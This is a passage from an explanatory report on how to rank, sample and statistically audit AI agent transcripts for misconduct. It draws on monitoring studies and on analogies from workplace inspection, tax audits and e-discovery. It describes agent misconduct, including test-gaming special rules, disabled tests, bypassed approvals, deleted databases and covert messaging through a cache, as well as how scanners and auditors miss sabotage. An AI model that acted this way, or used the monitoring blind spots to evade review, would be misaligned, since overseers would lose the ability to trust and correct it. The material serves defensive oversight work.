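| Expected loss (*pL*) | 6 | 20 |
| Expected loss that reading prevents (*pLqs*) | 2.7 | 8 |
| Value per minute (*v*) | 0.27 | 0.13 |

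Transcript A is far more likely to contain misconduct, but B has the larger expected loss, 20 compared with 6. Reviewing A still prevents more loss per minute, because an hour spent on six transcripts like A prevents a loss of 16.2 on average, compared with 8 for an hour spent on B.

Reading transcripts in order of *v* doesn't always make the best use of a fixed amount of time. If a reviewer has exactly an hour left and only A and B remain, starting with A leaves too little time for B, so the reviewer prevents 2.7 instead of the 8 that reading B would prevent. Computer scientists call choosing the best selection under a fixed limit the knapsack problem. The sorted list falls short of the best selection by at most the value of the first transcript that no longer fits, which is usually tiny compared with the total from 1,000 readings.

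The preventable share normally shrinks while a transcript waits. If nobody opens B for a month and *s* drops to 0.1, a minute spent on it is worth 0.017 instead of 0.13. But the agent that wrote a special rule for 29 February 2028 left code that won't get a new invoice wrong until 2032, so a reviewer can prevent as much harm by opening that transcript next month as by opening it today. When two transcripts have the same value per minute, reviewers should start with the one whose harm is still spreading.

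The formula also scores each transcript separately. If 60 transcripts contain the same bypass of a required approval, the first one a reviewer confirms is worth more than its score, because the team can then search for the others and fix the fault that caused them.

### How far to trust the estimates

The order depends heavily on B's estimated loss. B goes ahead of A if that loss is above 2,025 instead of the 1,000 assumed here. At 3,000, for example, B is worth 0.40 a minute. Nobody can estimate the cost of an intruder in a payment system to within a factor of two, so sensible people could easily disagree by enough to reverse the order.

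Many teams will have severity ratings, such as the 1-to-5 scale that METR's analysis agents used, instead of sums of money. Such ratings belong in the formula only if a 5 is five times as bad as a 1. If A's severity is 2 and B's is 5, A comes out about 80 times as valuable per minute as B, rather than twice. A team that ranked transcripts this way would almost never open one that pointed to an unlikely disaster.

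Ratings also depend on who designed the scale, as in the case of the false police tip. The organisation could ask several people to estimate losses separately, including someone who represents outsiders the agents might harm. It could then test each estimate at three times and at one third of its value, and look again at every transcript that moves on or off the reading list.

Errors in the probabilities matter more here than in a ranking by probability alone. If the 0.6 and the 0.02 came from a scanner calibrated on a test set that was half bad, the real probabilities at the organisation's base rate would be about one in 6,700 and one in 490,000. A would still be more likely to be bad than B, but by a factor of more than 70 instead of 30. A's value per minute would be five times B's instead of twice, and tripling B's loss would no longer put B first.

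### Errors that someone can fix

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a nearly identical formula on answers that an AI assistant might give. The formula multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and by a score for how easily someone could correct it, then divides by the cost of review. The paper sets that cost to 1 for every answer, so the test can't show whether dividing by reading time helps.

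The 720 answers were about company reports and scientific claims. Half were wrong because the researchers had altered them in one of five ways, such as changing a number or overstating how widely a finding applied. A reviewer could check 20% of the answers, or 144, so even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the 360 wrong answers unread.

Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, both at or near the limit. But the risk ranking included about 43 errors that someone could correct from the available evidence, while the review-value ranking included about 102. After those corrections, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking.

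Both rankings used the same risk scores, so a better detector can't explain that difference. In another comparison, with a stronger detector, all three versions of the ranking picked only wrong answers. Ranking by risk alone left 76.7% of the errors uncorrected, and ranking by risk times correctability left 60.0%. Adding impact raised the share to 66.7% because some high-impact errors were hard to correct.

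The result depends on assumptions about what a reviewer can correct, because no people reviewed the answers. Park and colleagues assigned each type of error a correctability score, from 1.00 for a wrong number down to 0.09 for an overstated scope. Under a separate rule, also based largely on the type of error, all 60 wrong numbers counted as corrected and none of the 60 overstatements did. A ranking that favoured wrong numbers was therefore likely to do well. The review-value ranking always won on this measure when the researchers randomly changed the underlying scores by up to 0.1, and it won 84% of the time with changes of up to 0.3.

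In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by type, the review-value ranking also never selected an overstated scope. It left about 12 percentage points more severity-weighted error unread than the risk ranking did. Reviewers of agent transcripts could make the same trade without noticing if they fill their week with small, easily repaired faults while serious ones wait because nobody is sure what to do about them.

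This experiment started with far more detected errors than anyone could review, whereas only about 1% of the organisation's flags are real. Until its scanner improves, the organisation will probably gain more from better estimates of *p* than from careful estimates of what reviewers can repair.

### When reading would change nothing

A reading can also be informative and still useless, if the organisation would do the same thing whatever the reviewer found. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call the relevant quantity boundary regret. It is the reward that someone would give up by sticking to the original decision after hearing from the reviewer:

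$$\text{BR} = \max_a \mathbb{E}[R_a \mid \text{report}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{a_0} \mid \text{report}]$$

Here *a*<sub>0</sub> is the action that looked best before the reading, and *R<sub>a</sub>* is the reward from action *a*. If *a*<sub>0</sub> still looks best afterwards, the boundary regret is zero.

Suppose a running agent has a 2% chance of misconduct. Stopping a harmless run causes a loss of 1 and letting a bad one continue causes a loss of 9, so the organisation stops any run with a probability of misconduct above 10% and lets this one continue. A reviewer would raise the alarm on 90% of bad runs and 10% of harmless ones, so an alarm would raise the probability to 15.5%. The expected loss would then be 1.397 from continuing and 0.845 from stopping, and the difference, 0.552, is the boundary regret. The reviewer has an 11.6% chance of raising an alarm, so reading the transcript reduces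 the expected loss by 0.064.

If a wrongful stop also caused a loss of 9, the organisation would stop only runs with a probability above 50%. The alarm would still multiply the probability by almost eight, but the run would continue either way, so the reading would have no value.

Shah and colleagues prove that expected boundary regret equals the whole value of consulting the person. The possible beliefs after the reading average out to the belief before it, so always choosing *a*<sub>0</sub> has the same expected reward with or without the reading. Any gain has to come from cases where the reading changes the action.

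The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had checked the images for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each pair, a classifier estimated the probability of the condition, and the majority verdict of the other four radiologists counted as the correct answer. The researchers compared six ways to choose which images the radiologist should review, with review budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

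They also varied the rewards. In the first scheme, each correct decision earned 1 point. In the second, correctly reporting a condition earned 5 points and correctly ruling one out earned 1. The third reversed these values. The table gives the points gained per 1,000 images compared with no review.

| Images to review first | Equal rewards, 5% budget | Equal rewards, 20% | Finding a condition earns 5, 5% budget | Finding a condition earns 5, 20% | Ruling one out earns 5, 5% budget | Ruling one out earns 5, 20% |
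|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 45.9 | 163.8 | 51.4 | 191.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Closest to the point where the decision changes | 39.5 | 143.8 | 49.0 | 188.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Highest entropy | 39.5 | 143.8 | 42.9 | 148.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Where the radiologist should improve the prediction most | 20.9 | 91.5 | 33.0 | 128.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Where a trained classifier predicts a better decision | 15.2 | 69.7 | 47.7 | 187.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
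| Random | 18.4 | 76.1 | 31.3 | 108.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With equal rewards, boundary regret did better than closeness to the decision point in at least 20 of the 25 pairs at every budget. When the reward for finding a condition was higher, the two mostly tied, though closeness did slightly better at the 50% budget. When the reward for ruling out a condition was higher, hardly any review was worthwhile, and the estimated boundary regret was zero for every image in 18 of the 25 pairs. Only the rewards changed between these settings, and the radiologists' knowledge stayed the same.

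These gains came from a classifier that made many mistakes. With equal rewards and a 5% budget, reviewing 50 images at random added 18.4 points, so on balance more than a third of those reviews corrected a wrong decision. In the organisation's transcripts, only about one in 10,000 random reviews would find something to correct. Shah and colleagues could also estimate how each radiologist tends to respond because all five had read the same images, whereas the organisation has few confirmed cases from which to learn this about its reviewers.

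The simpler rule of first reading the transcripts scored closest to the decision point did nearly as well in two of the three schemes and needs no record of past readings. For transcripts, the decision point depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and it is rarely a score of 0.5. If the organisation would stop an agent at a 10% chance of misconduct, a run at 9% should be read before one at 50%, because the organisation should already have stopped the run at 50%.

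Boundary regret assumes a fixed list of actions, but a reviewer who found hundreds of agents using a software cache as a message board might propose a response that isn't on the list. The measure is therefore better suited to decisions about particular runs than to searches for new kinds of misconduct.

### What workplace inspectors could have prevented

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also has far more workplaces to check than it can visit. It oversees about 8 million and, with its state partners, visits fewer than 1% of them a year. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which OSHA chose some of those visits at random from a list of dangerous workplaces.

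Each year OSHA made two lists of surveyed workplaces based on their injury rates two years earlier. The first had the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates, and the second had about 7,000 with the next highest. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, local offices that couldn't visit every workplace on a list entered the number they could visit, and software picked that many at random. The researchers could therefore compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that weren't picked.

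An inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if OSHA had spent the same number of inspections differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their results:

| Workplaces to inspect | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
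|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past, averaged over four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that inspections don't necessarily do the most good at the workplaces with the worst records, which is why the formula for transcripts includes *q* and *s*. But ranking workplaces by the effect of an inspection did barely better than ranking them by predicted injuries, and a simple four-year average achieved most of the gain. Injury rates fluctuate from year to year, as Conversable Economist points out, so a single bad year may reflect one accident that the firm has already dealt with.

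The organisation could apply a similar rule by ranking its agents and task types on several months of confirmed misconduct instead of last week's. But OSHA had an advantage, because workplaces reported their injuries whether or not an inspector had visited. The organisation learns of most misconduct only by reading transcripts, so unless it also reads some at random, it will record more misconduct wherever reviewers have already looked.

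Transcripts probably also vary more than workplaces in how much harm a reader can still prevent. Deleting a database with no backup causes a large loss that nobody can undo, but if an agent has stolen a password and not yet used it, someone can still prevent all of the harm. Leaving *s* out could therefore do the organisation more harm than we would expect from the small difference between 2.1 and 2.2.

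The size of the benefit from inspections is uncertain. Arnold Ventures supported a randomized trial and summarized it in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The researchers' prespecified analysis found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years, a 4% drop that just missed statistical significance. This estimate is conservative because it doesn't adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that OSHA later inspected. OSHA never used the alternative rules, so the figures for them are estimates from past data.

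Conversable Economist also says that the US tax authority favours audits in which it can easily prove wrongdoing, so it often checks people on low incomes. Ten audits of very rich people might find nothing in nine cases and $500,000 in the tenth. Reviewers of transcripts might face a similar temptation. If an organisation judged them by the share of their readings that uncovered misconduct, it would push them to favour A over B, even where B was worth more per minute.

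### How much do people notice?

In the formula, a reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising the misconduct in A and a 50% chance in B. Even 50% may be too high for the hardest kinds of misconduct. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher play a misaligned AI system. The researcher carried out ten research projects honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions intended to reach a wrong conclusion. Another 25 people completed 104 audits of the 22 records without knowing which were sabotaged.

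The auditors received the final report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, and two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. They could use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026 and rerun experiments with no limit on computing. They had 90 minutes of active work per audit and could stop the clock while a program ran. Their instructions gave a 50% chance that a given record was sabotaged.

After 90 minutes, the auditors' median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. If someone picked one audit of each kind at random, the sabotaged project would have the higher estimate 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. The rate was 51% after 30 minutes and 56% after an hour, but the improvement is also uncertain.

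Identifying the specific fault was harder. The sabotaged records contained 33 planted faults, and the auditors had 155 opportunities to identify one. They fully identified the fault in 17% of those opportunities and partly identified it in 9%. They missed 16 of the 33 faults entirely.

Shenoy and colleagues counted a record as flagged when an auditor's estimate was 50% or higher. By that measure, 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones produced flags. They calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of flags would be correct. At the organisation's base rate of 0.01%, about one flag in 6,400 would be correct. A project flagged by a reviewer this inaccurate would be hardly more likely to be sabotaged than one picked at random.

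These results suggest a much lower *q* for some transcripts. If B contained sabotage of this kind, the 17% rate of full identification would be the most useful figure, because a vague suspicion doesn't tell anyone what to repair. With *q* at 0.17 and a reading time of 90 minutes, B's value falls from 0.13 to 0.03 a minute, about a ninth of A's. People should still look for sabotage, but where they recognise so little of it, the organisation may gain more by improving how they read than by changing the order.

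Having more than one person read the same transcript can improve accuracy. With half credit for a partial identification, a single audit scored 22% on average, and the best findings from two audits together scored 34%. The second reading added a little over half as much as the first, so it is a better use of time than reading a new transcript only if the new one is worth less than about half as much as the first. This assumes that somebody can tell which of the two auditors is right.

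AI models may be better than people at this kind of reading. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults and GPT-6 Astra 26%, although neither could run experiments. They ranked a sabotaged project above an honest one 73% and 74% of the time, respectively. The intervals for their lead over people include zero, but only narrowly for identifying faults. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two faults that every person missed, and people fully identified one that every model missed. Even with all the audits combined, 13 faults were not fully identified.

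An unexpected result was weak evidence of sabotage, because when researchers tried to predict the results of six of the experiments in advance, they got only 40% fully right.

Shenoy and colleagues studied something close to a worst case. The saboteur was an expert who had already seen the honest results and had as much time as they needed to plan. Honest research contains mistakes, which look much like sabotage. An agent that deletes a customer's database leaves clearer evidence, and a reviewer may recognise it nearly every time, so the organisation would need a separate estimate of *q* for each kind of misconduct. The experiment used only one saboteur and a small set of projects, and some auditors had little experience of AI safety research.

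### Missing what is rare

The auditors knew that about half the records contained sabotage. Reviewers of real transcripts may go weeks without seeing serious misconduct, and psychologists have found that people tend to miss things they seldom see, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

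Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal screening than in that session.

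Rarer targets seem even harder to spot. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Not every experiment finds that people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Some laboratory misses may come from a habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. A reviewer who spends forty minutes on a transcript and writes down a verdict is less likely to make that mistake.

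Boredom is a more plausible danger for someone reading logs. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect.

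The people in these experiments searched images rather than transcripts. Searching an image takes seconds and depends on where people look, while a transcript reviewer has to follow an argument over many pages. The organisation can't assume the same figures apply to its reviewers, but they are a reason to measure how much its reviewers miss.

Its first scanner has a precision of about 1%, so about ten of every 1,000 transcripts it flags are bad. In the 2005 experiment, people missed 30% of targets that were this rare. If reviewers did as badly, they would find seven of the ten. Adding the second scanner raises precision to as much as 15%, which might also make reviewers more alert. Misconduct is far rarer among unflagged transcripts than targets were in any of these experiments. If the first scanner catches 98% of cases, a team reading 1,000 unflagged transcripts a week would come across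 a bad one about once every ten years.

Rarity can also lead reviewers to report too much. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts missing rare targets with widening a category as clear examples of it become scarce. Reviewers who hadn't seen a serious case for months might start to report trivial ones.

Most attempts to reduce the misses have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing searchers to wait before answering, recording them on video, and telling them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Becker and colleagues had more success when they scattered 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches and pointed out each one after the person had answered. People then found more of the real targets, seemingly because targets felt more common,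 but the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

Other results for planted targets are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of common targets, also increased false alarms. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, false alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

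Airports in many countries insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of travellers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. The organisation could similarly place 20 transcripts with known misconduct among its 1,000 weekly readings. This would use 2% of the review budget, raise the share of bad transcripts among the flagged ones from 1% to 3%, and measure *q*. If reviewers caught 14 of the 20, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. After five weeks at the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%. The planted transcripts would have to be as hard to recognise as real misconduct, or the organisation would overestimate its reviewers' accuracy and rank the difficult transcripts too high.

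## How can random reading show what the ranking missed?

Planted transcripts measure how much misconduct reviewers recognise in the transcripts they open, but not how much the scanner fails to flag. If the hypothetical organisation reads only flagged transcripts, its records will contain only the kinds of misconduct its scanner already detects.

Suppose the scanner looks for agents that disable tests but doesn't recognise special rules written to pass a test, such as the rule for 29 February 2028. After a year, reviewers may have confirmed several hundred disabled tests and no special rules. A manager who reads these records could reasonably conclude that the agents never write such rules. If developers then train a new scanner on the same records and count every unflagged transcript as harmless, they will teach it that special rules are harmless.

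The number of bad transcripts on record can also fall while the agents get worse. Suppose 60 of the 98 bad transcripts that the scanner flags each week involve deletion commands. A new model instead deletes files through scripts that the scanner doesn't recognise. The number of flagged bad transcripts falls to 38, and the new model appears to behave much better than the old one.

The organisation can guard against this with a random reserve, a fixed part of the review budget for reading randomly chosen transcripts that the scanner did not flag. The reserve also gives every transcript some chance of being read, which might deter a model that takes detection into account.

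### What 200 unflagged transcripts can prove

Suppose that each week reviewers read 800 of the 10,097 flagged transcripts and 200 of the 989,903 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. The 800 flagged transcripts contain about eight bad ones, and 1,000 would contain about ten, so reviewers read about two fewer bad flagged transcripts a week than if they read only flagged ones.

The reviewers find eight bad transcripts among the 800, or 1%. This suggests that all the flagged transcripts include about 100 bad ones, with a 95% interval from 44 to 198. The reviewers find none among the 200 unflagged transcripts.

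The rule of three gives an upper limit on what they could have missed. If a share *m* of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance that *n* random readings include no bad one is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly *e*<sup>−*nm*</sup>. The limit is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-nm}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 200 readings, the limit is 1.5%, and 1.5% of 989,903 is nearly 15,000. The scanner caught about 100 bad transcripts, which could be all of them or only 100 out of about 15,000, so its recall could be anything from under 1% to 100%.

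In this example the scanner missed only two bad transcripts, but even if it had missed 100, reviewers reading 200 transcripts at random would still have found none of them 98% of the time.

The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only 70%, their 200 readings count as only 140, and the limit rises to 2.1%, or about 21,000 bad transcripts that the ranking missed.

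### How many readings would prove more?

The organisation could combine its readings of unflagged transcripts over many weeks. The table assumes that the scanner flags exactly 100 bad transcripts a week, and that reviewers never find a bad one among the unflagged ones.

| To show that recall is at least | Missed transcripts a week must be below | Unflagged readings needed | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
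| 10% | 900 | 3,300 | 4 months |
| 50% | 100 | 29,700 | 3 years |
| 80% | 25 | 118,800 | 11 years |
| 90% | 11 | 270,000 | 26 years |

A single bad transcript among the readings would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the reviewers would need over 50% more readings to reach the same limit. Developers will also replace both the agents and the scanner many times in 11 years, so the early readings will be poor evidence about the current versions. For misconduct as rare as one transcript in 10,000, random human reading can't show that a scanner has high recall.

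Random reading works much better for common behaviour. In the public coding sessions that Zhang studied, the rate of severe overselling was about 2%. If 2% of the organisation's transcripts contained it, and the scanner still had 98% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, finding no cases in 200 random unflagged transcripts would show that recall was at least 57%. If recall were only 50%, the reviewers would have an 87% chance of finding at least one missed case. The reserve is therefore worth having because it can quickly reveal that a scanner misses a common behaviour, even if it can't establish how many rare cases the scanner misses.

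### Weighting each reading by its chance of selection

Reviewers will usually want to read a larger share of the transcripts that look worst. The bad transcripts they find will then give a misleading picture of the whole collection unless they correct for the unequal chances of selection. Inverse-probability weighting does this by counting each bad transcript as 1/*π* transcripts, where *π* was its chance of being read:

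$$\hat{T}=\sum_{i\ \text{read}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a bad transcript and 0 for a harmless one. A bad transcript with a 4% chance of selection adds 25 to the estimated total if reviewers read it and 0 if they don't, so on average it adds 0.04 × 25 = 1. The estimated total is therefore correct on average.

Suppose the organisation divides its flagged transcripts into the 1,000 with the highest scores, which contain 50 bad ones, and the other 9,097, which contain 48. In one week the reviewers find 22 bad transcripts:

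| Group | Transcripts | Read | Bad ones found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring flags | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Other flags | 9,097 | 400 | 2 | 22.7 | 45 |
| Unflagged | 989,903 | 200 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 |

The estimate is 95 bad transcripts, close to the true 100. Without the weights, someone might see 22 bad transcripts among the 1,000 read and infer that the million contained 22,000.

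Being correct on average is less reassuring for the unflagged group, because no single week's estimate for it will be close to the true count of two. About once in 2,500 weeks, reviewers will happen to open one of the two bad transcripts, and the estimate will jump to around 5,000. In every other week, the group will add nothing to the estimate. The organisation should therefore publish the upper limit from the rule of three alongside the estimate.

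Reviewers could also split the unflagged group, since a scanner's misses may be more common just below the flagging threshold. If they read 100 of the 20,000 transcripts just below it and 100 of the rest, each bad transcript they found would count as 200 in the estimate if it came from the first group and about 9,700 if it came from the second. Splitting the group this way would make the estimate more precise if most misses were near the threshold, but less precise if most were elsewhere.

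Weighting requires every transcript to have a known chance of selection above zero. If reviewers never open transcripts in languages they can't read, misconduct in those transcripts adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is. The same is true of runs that never entered the collection, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's fourth incident. Reviewers should also leave out of the estimate any transcript they opened because a colleague mentioned it, since nobody knows its chance of selection.

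### Reading more where the scanner is unsure

The organisation has a scanner's verdict on every transcript, but the estimate above uses those verdicts only to form groups. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's predictions in the estimate itself and have people label more of the cases on which the model is unsure. If the scanner gives each transcript a probability *f<sub>i</sub>* of misconduct, the estimated total is

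$$\hat{T}=\sum_{\text{all } i} f_i+\sum_{i\ \text{read}}\frac{y_i-f_i}{\pi_i}$$

The first sum is the scanner's own estimate for the whole collection. The second corrects it using the scanner errors that reviewers found, weighted according to each transcript's chance of selection. If the scanner's probabilities are too low, the corrections tend to raise the total. The combined estimate is therefore correct on average even when the scanner is inaccurate.

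The scanner's quality does affect how much the estimate varies. It varies least when the chance of reading a transcript is proportional to the scanner's typical error on it. For a calibrated scanner, that error is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *f* is the transcript's score. This gives 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.1 for a score of 0.01, so reviewers should read transcripts scored 0.5 about five times as often as those scored 0.01.

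Suppose a smaller collection has 10,000 transcripts. The scanner gives 9,000 of them a score of 0.01 and the other 1,000 a score of 0.5. If it is calibrated, about 590 transcripts are bad. Reviewers have time to read 500 transcripts.

| Method | Confident cases read | Doubtful cases read | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading, ignoring the scanner | 450 | 50 | ±201 |
| Random reading to correct the scanner | 450 | 50 | ±157 |
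| More reading where the scanner is unsure | 321 | 179 | ±117 |

If reviewers corrected the scanner in the ordinary way, they would need about 870 random readings to match the last row. The method in the middle row is roughly what statisticians call prediction-powered inference.

Uncertainty sampling favors cases with uncertain predictions, so reviewers can't simply average the resulting labels to estimate how common misconduct is. Active statistical inference also gives confident cases some chance of selection, and it weights the reviewed cases to correct for their unequal chances. Zrnic and Candès prove that their confidence intervals are valid with any prediction model and any distribution of data. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and protein research, the method reached the same accuracy with far fewer labels than methods that don't adapt which items people label.

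Choosing transcripts by the scanner's uncertainty can do worse than random reading if the scanner is confident and wrong. Suppose 10% of the 9,000 confident cases are actually bad, although the scanner scored them all 0.01. The reviewers read few of these cases, so each error they find among them counts as 28 cases in the estimate, instead of 20 with random reading. The estimate is still correct on average, but its margin of error is about ±310, compared with ±288 for random reading.

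*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this weakness by mixing random and uncertainty-based selection according to how good the uncertainty scores are. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead use a program to learn how strongly selection should depend on the scores. The program searches a limited family of smooth rules for the one that gives the least variable estimate. They tested the method on medical images, social science data and protein research, including an estimate of how the odds of a breast cancer subtype differ between demographic groups.

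None of these methods solves the problem of rare, confident misses. A rule based on uncertainty will almost never select them, and a program can't learn where the scanner goes wrong until reviewers have found enough of its errors.

### One set of readings for two purposes

Tax authorities also have to choose between finding cases and measuring how many there are. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants audits that recover unpaid tax, but policymakers also rely on it for an accurate estimate of how much people underpay. It has selected some returns for audit because they look suspicious and, separately, others at random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson et al., 2022) used the agency's masked audit records to test whether a single selection could serve both purposes.

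Their method selects tax returns partly at random, giving those with a higher predicted yield a higher chance. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the agency can make an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers. The method recovered about as much money as methods aimed more directly at revenue, though its estimates varied more. The agency can adjust how much revenue it gives up for a steadier estimate.

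The hypothetical organisation could make the same adjustment. All three plans in the table keep 200 readings for unflagged transcripts and divide the other 800 between the two groups of flags.

| Highest-scoring flags read | Other flags read | Bad transcripts found on average | What each find among the other flags counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 40 | No estimate possible |
| 700 | 100 | 36 | 91 |
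| 400 | 400 | 22 | 23 |

The middle plan looks best for most weeks. It finds about four fewer bad transcripts but gives an unbiased estimate for the flags that reviewers would otherwise never open. The last plan finds 18 fewer in exchange for a steadier estimate. That may be worth it in a week when the organisation has to compare two models, but it would be a serious loss if many of the missed transcripts contained harm that someone could still stop.

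Henderson and colleagues also found that the methods that recovered the most money tended to audit fewer returns that needed no change. That is an advantage in taxation, where an audit burdens the taxpayer even if it finds nothing. Reading a harmless transcript mostly takes the reviewer's time, although it may expose a customer's private data. Random selection is therefore easier to justify for transcripts than for tax returns.

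### How lawyers test the discarded pile

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of emails and files for documents that meet certain criteria, which the other side typically sets (Grossman and Cormack, 2018, *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*). Lawyers often have a program rank the documents and then discard the lowest-ranked ones without reading them. They can then read a random sample of the discarded documents to find out what they missed. The share of discarded documents that are relevant is called the elusion rate.

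Suppose the lawyers have found 9,000 relevant documents and discarded 85,000. They read 1,500 of the discarded documents at random and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. That suggests 850 missed documents in the whole pile, so the estimated recall is

$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+0.01\times 85{,}000}\approx 91\%$$

In the lawyers' test, the 95% interval for the elusion rate puts recall between about 87% and 95%, a useful result for 1,500 readings. The test works because relevant documents are common in the lawyers' collection. If the hypothetical organisation read 1,500 unflagged transcripts and found nothing, it could conclude only that its scanner's recall was at least 5%.

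A low elusion rate can also be misleading. Only 0.01% of the organisation's transcripts are bad, so even a scanner that flagged transcripts at random would have an elusion rate of about 0.01%. The organisation should always convert the rate into a number of bad transcripts missed and compare it with the number found.

The test also depends on how well people recognise relevant documents. Court papers quoted on the web page *Maura R. Grossman and Gordon V. Cormack* cite a 2011 article in which manual reviewers identified between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, while technology-assisted review returned between 67% and 86%. If the lawyers in the example recognised only half of the relevant documents in their sample of the discarded pile, the real number missed would be 1,700 and recall would be 84%.

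Random selection is useful for this kind of test but is a poor way to train the program that ranks the documents. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared three ways of choosing training documents on eight review tasks, with a simulated human reviewer. In continuous active learning, the program repeatedly presents the documents it scores highest and learns from each verdict. Simple active learning is another name for uncertainty sampling. In passive learning, people choose the training documents without the program's help, and may do so at random.

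The researchers measured how much reading each method needed to reach a given recall. Active learning that began with a keyword search needed significantly less reading than passive learning. Continuous active learning was generally better than choosing uncertain documents, and it avoided the difficult decision of when to stop training. Even passive learning needed less reading when it began with a keyword search instead of a random sample.

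An organisation that reads transcripts should probably divide its reading the same way, using high-scoring transcripts to find cases and train the scanner, and random ones to measure what the scanner misses. But the lawyers knew what they were looking for. A program that keeps presenting documents similar to those already found may never find a kind of misconduct that nobody has described.

Even in law, it isn't clear how good a result has to be. *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* reports that in January 2021 no organisation was setting standards for these tools or certifying them, and people still disagreed about what counted as an acceptable result. A company that reviews its own agents has no opposing side to challenge its answer, so it should choose the recall it needs before it looks at the sample.

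### Using a second scanner to extend the reserve

Since people can read so few unflagged transcripts, the organisation could give a large random sample of them to a second scanner that is built differently. Suppose this scanner reads 100,000 unflagged transcripts and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This would cost about $150 at the price of the cheapest judge that Phan and colleagues tested. The scanner would raise about 100 false alarms, which reviewers could easily check within the reserve of 200 readings. Suppose also that they find no misconduct in any transcript it flags.

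If the second scanner catches 80% of the bad transcripts that the first one misses, its search is equivalent to 80,000 perfect readings. By the rule of three, the first scanner then missed at most about 37 bad transcripts in the whole unflagged group, so its recall is at least 73%. The 200 human readings alone showed only that its recall was above 0.7%.

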